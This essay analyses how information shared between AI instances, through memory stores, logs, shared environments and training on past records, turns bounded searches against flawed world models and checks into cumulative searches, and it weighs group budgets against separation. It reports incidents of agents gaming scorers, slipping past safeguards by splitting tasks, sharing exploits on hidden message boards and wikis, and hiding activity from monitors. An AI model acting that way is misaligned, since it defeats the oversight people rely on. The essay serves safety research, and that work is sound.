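# How information shared between AI instances turns many limited searches into one cumulative search

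## Limited searches, errors in world models and the ways instances share what they find

AI developers usually run many copies of a model at once. Each copy working on its own task is an *instance*. One proposal for keeping instances safe is to check their plans automatically against a world model, which is a model of how the world behaves. Because the world model will contain mistakes, the proposal also limits how hard each instance may search for a plan that passes. The limit is meant to keep the instance from finding the rare plans that pass only because of a mistake.

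The proposal doesn't account for information shared between instances. Instances can often read what others found, in shared notes, in logs or on the public web, and developers train new models on records of old ones. Each instance can then start where another stopped, and many limited searches become one *cumulative search* that no single limit covers. A developer could respond by counting all the connected instances as one search, cutting the connections, or keeping them and restricting what information instances can share.

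### Checking a plan against a world model

A *world model* is a formal or learned description of how the world behaves, which a computer can use to predict what a plan would do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a family of safety methods built around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a mathematical statement of the effects people will accept, and the verifier is a program that tries to prove that the AI system or its output meets the specification. If the model predicts an acceptable result, the plan goes ahead.

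A safety proof applies to the real world only as far as the world model is correct, and Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much model error weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. They would prefer models audited by experts or verified against physics, but for systems that deal with people or the economy, they expect to need models learned or written by a machine.

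They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that good enough models are possible. They may be right, but the particular model used to check plans could still be inaccurate about the plans a search selects. The calculation with ε has the same weakness if ε comes from ordinary behaviour, because a search keeps the plans the model scores highest instead of sampling them in the ordinary way.

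### Why a harder search finds the mistakes

A *model error* is a place where the world model, or another automatic check, rates a plan as better or safer than it is. An *exploit* is a plan that scores well because of a model error. Any plan's predicted score is its true value plus some error, so picking the highest score favours both good plans and plans whose errors raise their scores. If a thousand plans have exactly equal merit and the model's errors average out to zero, the top-ranked plan is the one the model overrates most.

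*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, proves that even a model with no bias on any single candidate overestimates the candidate it selects. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Ramasubramanian (2026), in *The Tail and the Judge*, writes that a planner will seek out "exactly the regions where its world model is most optimistically wrong".

The standard historical example comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), in which a small agent was trained entirely inside a learned simulation of a level of the video game Doom, where the player survives by dodging fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some runs, and it could make a half-formed fireball vanish. These tricks don't work in the real game. At the simulation's least random setting, the agent survived an average of 2,086 time steps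 in the simulation but 193 in the real game, where random play averages 210. The simulated monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so this well-known comparison slightly overstates the agent's ingenuity. Adding randomness to the simulation made its faults harder to exploit. At a much noisier setting, the agent averaged 918 time steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

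Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found the same thing within a single search. Their planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that a learned world model rates best, samples again around those, and repeats. They executed the current plan after every round. On a task that required steering through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. On all 61 problems where they could compare an early plan that worked with a final plan that failed, the model rated the failed plan higher. Scores computed from the model's own predictions separated good plans from bad ones only slightly better than chance.

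This is common but not universal. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports a task on which a wider search raised success, even though the plan that scores best under the model can miss the goal. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that a planner combining gradient-based optimization with sampling exploited its model more than sampling alone. The outcome probably depends on whether the search can reach a large error in the model.

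In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used one fixed world model to rank plans from different sources, then executed the plans. The model's rankings correlated usefully with real outcomes for action sequences from recorded behaviour (0.41), but not for plans that a long search had already tuned against the model (−0.03). A check that works fairly well on ordinary plans can therefore be worthless on optimized ones. This matters for sharing because a plan from another instance may be the product of a long search.

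### Best-of-n and the quantilizer

A *bounded search* has a fixed limit on how many options it tries or how strongly it favours the best ones. The simplest kind is best-of-n, which draws n options from the system's *base distribution*, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. The base distribution is the range of actions the system would produce before any selection, with their probabilities. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure step by step. Picking the best of n applies about log₂(n) *bits of selection*, so the best of 16 is 4 bits and the best of 1,024 is 10. An *optimization budget* is the total selection a system may apply before its designers stop trusting the check.

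Khalaf and colleagues proved that, as n grows, true quality either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once. In the troublesome case, it rises and then falls, so the best n is at the peak. Their algorithm for finding the peak requires true scores, which is a problem for anyone using a proxy because true scores are hard to get.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the other kind, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. This agent ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches an ordinary maximizer.

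Its appeal is a guarantee that needs no knowledge of where the model errors are. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out, a quantilizer picks any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability and c(a) for a hidden cost that is never negative. Since Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

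expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

Suppose q = 0.1 and the base distribution contains one disastrous exploit, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a harm of 1,000, while everything else is harmless. The expected harm under the base distribution is 0.1, so the quantilizer's is at most ten times that, or 1. It reaches 1 if the check ranks the exploit first, because the exploit is then in the top tenth and the quantilizer picks it once in 1,000 decisions on average. A maximizer would then pick it every time, for a harm of 1,000. The expected harm from best-of-n is at most n times that of the base distribution, because the harm of the option it returns cannot exceed the total harm of the n options drawn.

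The guarantee covers only one decision, and the risk it allows is a multiple of the base distribution's risk. It also assumes that the check's hidden mistakes overrate actions, and only up to some limit. Carey showed that if the hidden part of an action's value can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. In his experiments on three simulated tasks, quantilizers beat maximizers on the true objective in all three, but clearly beat imitation in only one.

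For connected instances, the condition to watch is that the base distribution stays fixed. Suppose another instance leaves a note describing the exploit, and an instance that reads it would now try the exploit one time in ten before any selection. The expected base cost is then 100 and the ceiling is 1,000, the full cost of the disaster. The inequality still holds but no longer provides any protection, even before selection compounds over further rounds.

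### Four channels

A *channel* is any path by which what one instance finds can change what another does.

The most visible way instances share what they find is a *shared memory store*, a set of files or a database that several instances can read and write across tasks. Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs Anthropic's Claude models as agents, offers one. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts without memory of earlier sessions by default, but a developer can attach up to eight stores to it. The agent sees each store as an ordinary folder, which it can read and write unless the developer chooses otherwise. The store stays in sync across the sessions that share it.

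Suppose an instance learns that a safety check skips files in a certain folder, and notes in a shared memory store that putting files there avoids errors. A later instance on a different task reads the note and starts with that knowledge. It will probably read the store early in its task. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which covers a related feature, includes a standing instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. This channel is at least easy to inspect, since Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that traces each memory to the agent and session that wrote it.

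Logs and tool outputs contain discoveries that nobody meant to share. A tool output is the text a program returns to an instance, such as an error message, a test result or a grader's comments. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a grader that scores an agent's work against a written standard and tells it what to fix before another attempt. Every comment also reveals something about the grader and stays in the transcript for later readers.

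That reader may be another AI job. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process, still in research preview, that reads a memory store and 1 to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new, reorganized store for future sessions. The process leaves the original store unchanged, and a developer can review the new one before using it or let the updates happen automatically. Anthropic advertises that the process finds patterns no single agent can see, including "workflows that agents converge on". If agents converge on a workflow because a faulty check lets it through, the process could record it as good practice even if no agent had noticed the fault.

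Instances also share the environments they work in. In the same service, a lead agent can split a job among specialists that work in parallel on one filesystem. A helper script or saved result left there affects whichever instance uses it next, even if its author wrote no explanation. The public web and public code are the largest environments of this kind. An instance at one company can publish a workaround that an instance at another company finds through a search months later, and neither company controls both the publishing and the searching.

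The last channel is training on past use. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory in external stores from memory in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer might collect transcripts, keep those that scored well, and train the next model to behave like them. If the scores come from a faulty check, the developer keeps exploits along with good work. Later instances then become more likely to use those exploits, without any stored text that they read or that someone could delete. In the quantilizer's terms, training changes the base distribution for every copy at once.

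### Deliberate exploits and accidental ones

Sometimes an instance recognises a flaw and decides to exploit it. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a self-improving research agent, describes four incidents in which agents gamed their scoring. In two, the agents wrote about the exploit in their reports before the operator spotted it in the scores. One group listed the loophole under "review risk", and another agent stated its intention in its notebook. Other runs reported faults in the operator's setup instead of exploiting them. Four incidents are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that reading agents' notes can catch a deliberate exploit with little effort.

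It would do much less against an exploit that selection picked out by accident. When best-of-n returns an option because an error inflated its score, no instance has noticed the flaw, so none has admitted to exploiting it. The memory store receives an honest record that the approach scored well. A filter that checks for bad intentions would pass this record, and a careful human might too, because it looks just like the useful advice the store is meant to hold.

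### Flawed graders and flawed world models

Most experiments on how instances share exploits study *reward hacking*, in which an instance passes an automatic check, such as a test or grader, by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task as intended. How far these results apply to world models is partly a mathematical question.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares faulty world models with reward hacking in simple, finite worlds. It defines a world model as exploitable if the model ranks one way of behaving above another when reality ranks them the other way round. Any such case can be recast as reward hacking, in which the world model is right and the score is wrong, but some faulty scores have no equivalent in a faulty world model. World models are also harder to make safe. If an agent chooses from a finite list of behaviours, then under mild conditions there is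 always an imperfect but useful score that never reverses a ranking. There is no such guarantee for world models. Their errors also build up over time. Lengthening the planning horizon from about 10 steps to about 100 makes the largest reversal allowed by the paper's simple bound a hundred times bigger.

A grader's flaw is also often easier to share than a world model's error, because it fits in a sentence such as "the test only checks the file name". Some world-model errors are much more specific. Tian and colleagues found bad plans in which each action was ordinary and the model mispredicted only the sequence, so a lesson drawn from one starting point may not work from another. But on their door task, the planner was exploiting wrong position labels in the training data, a persistent fault that many separate searches could find and describe. Experiments with graders are therefore a fair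 guide to whether a note, once written, changes what its readers do, but a weaker guide to how often a search of a world model would find something worth writing down.

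## The case for counting connected instances as one search

A plan's chance of passing because of a model error depends on all the selection behind it, whichever instances did the selecting. When one instance starts from the best plan another found, its result reflects the selection in both searches. A separate limit for each instance would be easiest to set, since developers start and stop instances one at a time, but it would cover only part of the search that produced the plan. The proposed remedy is to treat every group of instances that can pass findings to one another as a single search, with one optimization budget for the whole group.

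Experiments on planners, such as Tian and colleagues' task of steering through a door, support the premise that a longer search can end in a model error. Biologists and machine-learning researchers have worked out how selection builds up when each round starts from the result of the last. None of this work is about AI instances that share notes, so applying it to them is an inference, as are the calculations below for particular numbers of instances.

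### Single-step and cumulative selection

The idea comes from evolutionary biology. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins distinguished single-step selection, in which each try starts from scratch, from cumulative selection, in which the results of one round of sorting go into the next. His example was a monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar. Its chance of typing the 28 characters of METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL in one go is about 1 in 10⁴⁰. Dawkins then wrote a program that started from a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the phrase and bred the next generation from it. Three runs reached the phrase in 43, 64 and 41 generations. He estimated that the same computer would have needed about 10³⁰ years using single-step selection.

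Dawkins used clouds to explain what cumulative selection requires. A cloud may look like a weasel by luck, but it can't produce more clouds like it, so the likeness can't be improved on. Much the same is true of an instance with no channel to others. It may have found half of an exploit when its task ends, but no other instance can start from there. With a shared memory store, a later instance can read what the earlier one found and continue.

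Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that cumulative selection needs random variation, some states that last longer than others, and enough memory for new states to build on recent ones. He argues that it doesn't need a population or reproduction, so AI instances don't have to copy themselves to search cumulatively. He illustrates the process with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters. At one guess a second, fresh random guesses would take about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each correct letter stays fixed once it turns up, the lock opens in about ten minutes.

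Adding searchers does little to make up for a lack of memory. By Arthur's calculation, a billion random guesses would typically find a six-letter target, and a billion searchers making a billion guesses each would find a twelve-letter one. Multiplying the number of searchers by a billion therefore only doubles the length of the target they can find. This is the main reason to think that a very large number of separate instances might be safe even when a much smaller number of connected ones is not.

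### How repeated quantilization weakens the guarantee

Quantilizers let us state the difference exactly. As Carey explained, a quantilizer picks any given action at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution does. That limit applies to a single agent but extends easily to many.

Take M separate instances that all quantilize from the same fixed base distribution, and let C be the expected cost of one decision drawn straight from that distribution. Each instance has an expected cost of at most C/q. Expected costs add up whether or not the instances' choices are related, so

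total expected cost ≤ M × C/q.

Suppose q = 0.1, there are 1,000 instances, and the base distribution leads to disaster in one decision in a billion. If each instance makes one decision, its risk is at most one in 100 million, and their combined risk is at most one in 100,000. Doubling the number of instances doubles this combined limit.

Now connect the instances in sequence. The first quantilizes from the original distribution D. The second takes the first one's output distribution as its base, perhaps because it imitates the choices it reads in a log, and the third does the same with the second's. The first instance picks an action a with probability at most D(a)/q. The second picks it at most 1/q times as often as that, which is D(a)/q². After T rounds,

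expected cost per decision ≤ C/qᵀ.

With q = 0.1, the ceiling rises tenfold every round. After six rounds it is one in 1,000 for each instance. After nine it reaches 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. If 1,000 instances each make one decision at the six-round stage, the ceiling allows one disaster among them on average. For the separate instances it allowed one in 100,000.

The ceiling can be reached in practice. If the check ranks the exploit first, the exploit stays in the top tenth in every round, and its probability grows tenfold each round until the system always picks it. As long as the ranking stays the same, six rounds that each keep the top tenth amount to a single quantilizer that picks from the top millionth. Each instance in the chain keeps to a mild limit and breaks no rule written for individual instances.

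When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it warned that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* solves part of this problem for a single agent acting step by step. It gives an efficient algorithm for choosing a whole course of action under an unknown penalty, assuming that the penalties for different decisions are independent. That assumption is less plausible for connected instances, because one model error can affect many of their decisions. The method still suggests how a group budget could work, because it compares all behaviour with one fixed reference distribution. A developer could choose such a distribution before any sharing begins, then compare the whole group's behaviour with it after any number of rounds.

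Engineers also deliberately use repeated quantilization to get a powerful search. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* describes a standard procedure that scores a sample of solutions, refocuses the distribution on a top percentage of them and repeats. Tian and colleagues' planner, whose real success rate on the door task fell after 11 rounds, worked this way. A developer who lets mildly selective instances pass their results to one another could end up rebuilding that planner, with each instance acting as one round.

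### The same comparison in bits

Suppose 1,000 instances each return the best of 16 options, which is 4 bits of selection. If someone then picks the best of those results, the outcome is the best of 16,000 options, or about 14 bits. Pooling M parallel searches once therefore adds log₂(M) bits, about 10 in this case.

Selection adds up much faster over successive rounds. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that taking the best of N from a best-of-N distribution is equivalent to taking the best of N² from the original. T rounds are equivalent to the best of Nᵀ, so the bits of selection multiply by T. Six rounds of best-of-16 give 24 bits, equivalent to the best of nearly 17 million. On this count, six instances in a row, each taking the best of 16, can match a search over about a thousand times as many candidates as 1,000 such instances cover side by side.

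This comparison needs qualifying, because an instance that runs the second round literally needs 16 samples from the improved distribution, and each of those takes 16 samples from the original. Six literal rounds would take nearly 17 million samples. So if instances only pass finished plans upwards for comparison, the group applies no more selection than you would expect from its total number of tries. Arthur makes a similar distinction in biology. Pouring beads through finer and finer meshes only filters a fixed collection and never produces anything new, even though it resembles cumulative selection.

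The multiplication takes few samples when a reader can produce new options as good as those it read about. A note that explains why a plan scored well might make this possible. Each round then takes 16 samples, and six rounds take 96. Sessa and colleagues get the same reduction by training a model to produce in one try what best-of-N would have selected, then starting again from the improved model. They can therefore use a small N in each round, and they warn that too large an N eventually over-optimizes the score. Whether ordinary training on past use amplifies exploits in this way is a separate, experimental question.

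A developer should therefore worry more about shared methods than about shared answers. A store of high-scoring plans for unrelated tasks adds a few bits at most, while a store of advice on how to get plans past the check could add several bits with every generation of readers. Khalaf and colleagues describe a peak value of n, beyond which true quality falls. If a developer has set n at that peak for a lone instance, a connected group may be past it by the second round.

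### An exploit that takes five findings

The calculations so far concern complete plans, but an instance might also find an exploit piece by piece. For example, it might learn which folder a check skips, then how to write to that folder. Suppose an exploit requires five findings in a fixed order. Each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the next finding, and an instance recognises each one when it finds it.

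Suppose a search needs five findings, and each try has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing each one. If a single try had to produce all five, the search would take 10¹⁵ tries on average. If the search keeps what it finds but has to make the findings in order, Arthur's formula for L steps, each with probability p, gives an average of L/p − (L − 1), or 4,996 tries. If a try could produce any of the missing findings, in any order, the average would fall to about 2,300.

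A separate instance lies between these extremes because it remembers its own findings until its task ends. If it has 100 tries, each of which can yield at most the next finding, it completes the exploit only if five tries succeed. The chance of that is about 7 in 100 million. With 10,000 such instances, the chance that any of them finishes is about 0.07%. If the instances can continue from one another's findings, they need about 5,000 tries on average, which is the total for 50 instances.

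The large benefit of separation in those figures depends heavily on how long each instance may search. Dividing the same million tries among 1,000 separate instances gives each one 1,000 tries and about a 1 in 275 chance of finishing alone. The chance that at least one finishes is then about 97%.

| Arrangement | Total tries | Chance that the exploit is completed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 separate instances, 100 tries each | 1,000,000 | 0.07% |
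| 1,000 separate instances, 1,000 tries each | 1,000,000 | 97% |
| 50 connected instances, 100 tries each | 5,000 | 56% |
| 100 connected instances, 100 tries each | 10,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 instances in 1,000 separate groups of ten, 100 tries each | 1,000,000 | 97% |

The last row best shows why a connected group should be counted as one search. Ten connected instances with 100 tries each are equivalent to one instance with 1,000 tries. Connecting instances in groups of ten, with no contact between the groups, therefore raises the chance of a completed exploit from 0.07% to 97%, even though each instance still has only 100 tries.

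An instance working alone needs five successes to complete an exploit, so while its budget is small, its chance of finishing grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of tries. Giving it 1,000 tries instead of 100 makes it about 50,000 times more likely to finish, whereas running ten times as many separate instances makes a completed exploit at most ten times more likely.

Instances can build on each other's work even if they share notes only once. Suppose 10,000 instances run at the same time with 100 tries each and no contact, then leave their notes for a second 10,000. The luckiest instance in the first batch will probably have three of the five findings, and an instance in the second batch is almost certain to find the other two. The chance of completing the exploit by the end of the second batch is about 95%, compared with about 0.14% if the batches share no notes.

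Separation therefore protects well when an exploit takes several findings and each instance has far too few tries to collect them all. It protects poorly once an instance would on average make even one of the findings by itself, provided there are enough instances. It does nothing to prevent the discovery of an exploit that takes only one finding. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of making that finding, a million tries have a 63% chance of making it, whether or not the instances are connected. Connection matters after the discovery, because it lets every other instance use the finding.

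### Where the assumptions can fail

The five-step example assumes that an instance always recognises a correct finding. A similar speed-up in the mathematics of evolution depends largely on the same assumption. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) considers someone guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters. Guessing the whole word afresh each time takes about Kᴸ rounds. If someone tells the guesser after each round which letters are right, the guesser can keep those letters and needs only about K log L rounds, or about 400 for a word of 20,000 letters from a 40-letter alphabet.

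A safety check that returns only "pass" or "fail" on a complete plan gives a connected group much less help. If the five findings have no visible effect until all of them are in place, the group again needs 10¹⁵ tries. Partial scores and detailed error messages reveal partial progress, and repeated use of the same test set can too. False leads also make the search harder. If nine in ten recorded findings are wrong, and the group can learn which only from the finished exploit, a chain of five is right one time in 100,000.

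An instance can recognise a finding without understanding it. A plan that gained a few points because of a model error will stay in the records because of its score, and a later instance may improve on it in good faith. Each partial step only has to score better or look useful on its own. Dawkins admitted that his program was misleading here, because it judged every phrase by its likeness to a distant target. Evolution has no such target, and an honest group of instances isn't aiming for an exploit.

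Arthur illustrates the difficulty with a word puzzle in which a player changes one letter at a time and every step must be a real word. HEAD can become TAIL through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, but for other pairs of words the path may be extremely long or may not exist. An exploit is similarly hard to reach when its early steps look worthless or fail the check, because nobody has a reason to keep them.

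Findings must also survive being passed on. In Arthur's model, progress stops if the search loses correct pieces too quickly. Suppose a search needs five findings, in any order, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being made per try. By his formula, the limit is about a 1 in 4,000 chance per try of losing each finding already made. A text file easily stays below that limit, but a process that keeps rewriting and shortening the notes might not. A finding can also become useless if someone changes the software it describes.

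Even accurate findings may not combine. Tian and colleagues found errors that occur in particular sequences of ordinary actions. Ten such errors, discovered from ten different starting points, could be unrelated. The argument that shared findings compound is much stronger for a persistent fault that affects many tasks, such as the check never opening a certain type of file.

The quantilizer bound is also an upper limit, and it assumes that each round's output completely replaces the base distribution. In practice, instances will usually mix what they read with what they would have done anyway. Suppose a fraction w of an instance's base distribution comes from the previous round's output and the rest comes from the original distribution. If the bound after one round is m times the original risk, the bound after the next is (wm + 1 − w)/q times the original risk. With q = 0.1 and complete copying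 (w = 1), the multiple after six rounds is a million. It is about 35,000 if w is 0.5, and 55 if w is 0.1. If w is below 0.1, the multiple never exceeds a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. For w = 0.05, that limit is 19.

Compounding therefore occurs only when instances rely on shared material for more than the fraction q of what they consider. A developer could estimate the actual fraction, w, by comparing what instances propose with and without access to the shared store. An instance with a standing instruction to read its memory before doing anything else could easily be above the threshold.

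### Safe instances can make an unsafe group

Looking beyond search, Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that safety properties often fail to carry over from individuals to groups. A group may lack a safe property that all its members have, he writes, and it may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction, but incorrigible as a group.

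Anderson's clearest example is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group called GTG-1002 had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave them to other Claude agents. The individual tasks got past Anthropic's safeguards, although the campaign as a whole was plainly harmful. He also cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that watched one agent at a time failed against this tactic.

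The second example is closer to a cumulative search. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and used filenames in a compromised package manager as a hidden message board. Agents picked up exploits that others had posted there, and Anderson thinks they might otherwise have failed. He suggests that one could regard the whole swarm as a single agent less aligned than its members, which is close to counting connected instances as one search.

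The incidents are good evidence for the more modest claim that testing instances one at a time can miss what a group will do, but neither tests the arithmetic of compounding. The GTG-1002 hackers had Claude split up their own campaign to get past safeguards, which is different from instances building on one another's discoveries. In the OpenAI case, the agents that found the message board had probably already begun looking for ways to cheat, as Anderson acknowledges, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluation. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text, so connecting instances doesn't always make a search much stronger.

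Anderson holds only part of the view, since he doesn't propose a shared optimization budget. His practical complaint is that the reports developers publish with new models include almost no multi-agent evaluations. The only exceptions he finds are Vending Bench Arena, a contest between simulated businesses, and some basic tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. He adds that tests of single agents can't show how a larger swarm would develop.

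A developer who accepted the whole view would first work out which instances can affect which others. If one instance writes to a store, a second reads it and publishes some code, and a third finds the code, all three belong to one group. The developer would then set a budget for the group and count each round of selection against it. An audit log like the one Anthropic keeps for its memory stores would help, because it records which session wrote each memory. The developer would also need to know which sessions read each memory and how much the memory changed what they did, and nobody has that information for the public web.

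Evaluation would change too. A test that starts every instance with an empty memory store covers only the first round. To learn how the system behaves after six months of use, evaluators would have to run the group through many rounds, or at least test new instances with the store that older ones left. They would compare the results with behaviour before any sharing began, because comparing each round only with the previous one could make a large total change look like a series of small ones.

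### Whether one budget leaves enough for each instance

One objection is that a group budget would soon leave each instance with almost no room to search. Suppose instances build on the previous day's notes every day, and the developer wants to keep the risk per decision below one in 1,000 for a year. If the base risk is one in a billion, the group can multiply its risk by at most a million. Spread evenly over 365 rounds, that limit lets each day's instances discard only the worst 4% of their options. They would do little more than imitate the base distribution, so the developer would get hardly any benefit from the search. If they kept only the top tenth instead, the guarantee would be gone after nine days.

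The objection is weaker for large groups whose chains of readers and writers are short. A thousand instances that read the same store and never write to it make up one round, and picking the best of their results once uses only about 10 bits. The number of rounds in the longest chain matters far more than the number of instances. A developer could therefore leave a large group connected for one or two rounds without using much of the budget.

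The developer also needs to count selection against a shared budget only when it bears on the same errors. If one instance plans delivery routes and another designs proteins, and different world models check their plans, the second instance can learn little from the first's search about how to fool its own check. They could share notes and keep separate budgets. If the same program checks both, or both can exploit the same fault in the computer system they run on, they need a shared budget. Correcting an error restores some of the budget, because past selection in favour of that error no longer helps a plan to pass. But the developer has to find the error first, and the budget is needed because nobody knows where all the errors are.

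These refinements make the view workable for a team of instances on one project, where someone can count the rounds, but not for systems meant to keep learning from their own records for months. For those systems, the objection is right about the drawback, but the arithmetic behind the budget still holds, so a developer who ignores the limit loses the original guarantee. A developer who wants such a system has to periodically stop instances from passing records to later ones, or find another reason to trust those records.

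## The case for keeping instances separate

If a developer prevents instances from sharing any discoveries, it doesn't need a group budget, because total expected harm grows only in proportion to the number of instances. Separate instances could make the same kind of decision for years, and the upper limit on the risk of each decision would not rise.

Separation also makes a system much easier to test. If every instance starts with the same weights, similar instructions and an empty memory, evaluators can test fresh instances today and expect much the same behavior from new ones next year. When an instance does something alarming, investigators can look for the cause in one transcript instead of tracing it through thousands.

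Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building advanced AI out of many limited services, sets out a similar design in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He asks how to make it hard for several AI systems to collude in deceiving people. Collusion is easier, he writes, when the systems are alike, communicate freely and make repeated decisions that the others can observe. He would therefore apply fixed models to one problem after another, so that each decision is "history-blind", and allow communication only along a few chosen paths. He thinks developers have practical reasons to do this anyway, such as more stable results.

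Drexler is worried about deliberate deception, whereas a cumulative search can happen without any instance intending it. His measures would hinder both, since an instance can't build on earlier findings it can't see. But he also wants the systems to differ in history, knowledge and objectives, and copies of one model are mostly alike in these respects.

### What it takes to close each channel

The shared memory store is the easiest channel to close. The developer attaches no store, runs each task in a new *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment) and deletes the sandbox afterwards, all of which is ordinary engineering. But every instance then has to relearn what others have worked out.

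Keeping instances separate is much harder when they share services. An instance that writes software has to install packages, and it may need to look up documentation or submit jobs to a queue. Any service that several instances use becomes a channel if one instance's activity leaves a trace that another can see, even if nobody thinks of it as a place to leave messages. Wiping the sandbox doesn't remove that trace, which lies outside it. The developer has to give each instance its own copy of the service, or make sure the shared copy reveals nothing about how others have used it.

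Being sure that no trace remains is an old problem in computer security. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisits a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. The program might hide the data in the exact amount of its bill. To guarantee that nothing leaks, someone has to find and remove every possible channel, and Lampson suspected that this might be routinely impossible in even moderately complicated systems. If a channel had to stay, he advised making it as narrow as possible.

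Schroeder de Witt argues that even a narrow channel can do great harm, because capable agents with the same background knowledge can use it for whatever matters most. In the extreme case, a single bit may be enough. The exploit in the earlier example takes five findings. If each finding is one of about 1,000 possibilities that both instances could list, naming it takes about 10 bits. All five take about 50 bits, less than a seven-letter word stored as plain text.

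His argument assumes that the sender chooses what to leak for its effect. An instance that has stumbled on a model error without noticing has no reason to report it through a narrow channel. Small leaks are therefore dangerous mainly because they can spread exploits that instances recognise, while a large shared store also spreads exploits they haven't noticed.

Closing the log channel would leave only people to read the logs, and a large system produces more than people can read. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. The investigators had instances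 of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and say the job would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time they had. But other instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The instances reading the transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some of these instances had misled them.

A more realistic rule would let AI monitors read the logs but keep them off the tasks. The monitors would report only to people and couldn't write anything that a working instance might see. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from a different model family.

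A developer can easily keep the weights fixed while one release is in service, because a model's weights don't change unless someone trains it. When building the next model, the developer also has to exclude the old model's transcripts, and anything selected using them, from the training data. That requires careful record-keeping and means giving up valuable data, but a company can decide to do it.

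No company can do the same for everything instances publish, because other companies' instances can read it and other developers can train on it. Anderson thinks the Hugging Face incident will almost certainly appear in future training data, although he doesn't expect that alone to have a large effect. To close this channel completely, a developer would have to cut its instances off from the current web and train only on text from before AI agents were common, which would make many useful tasks impossible.

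Even limiting instances to reading the web has proved difficult. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes a public German wiki that AI agents edited about 17,000 times in May and June 2026, mainly to help one another with their tasks. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that they exchanged tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent left directions so that others could carry on. The programmer Simon Willison saw hints that agents had used many other wikis too.

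### Separate copies still make the same choices

If a developer closed every channel, the instances would no longer influence one another, but their behaviour still wouldn't be statistically independent, because they would have the same weights and often nearly the same instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike in situations where people would act in many different ways. In one experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave a branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. The agents had a forum, but since they all started together, shared habits are a more likely explanation than copying. In another experiment, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they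 were free to write about anything.

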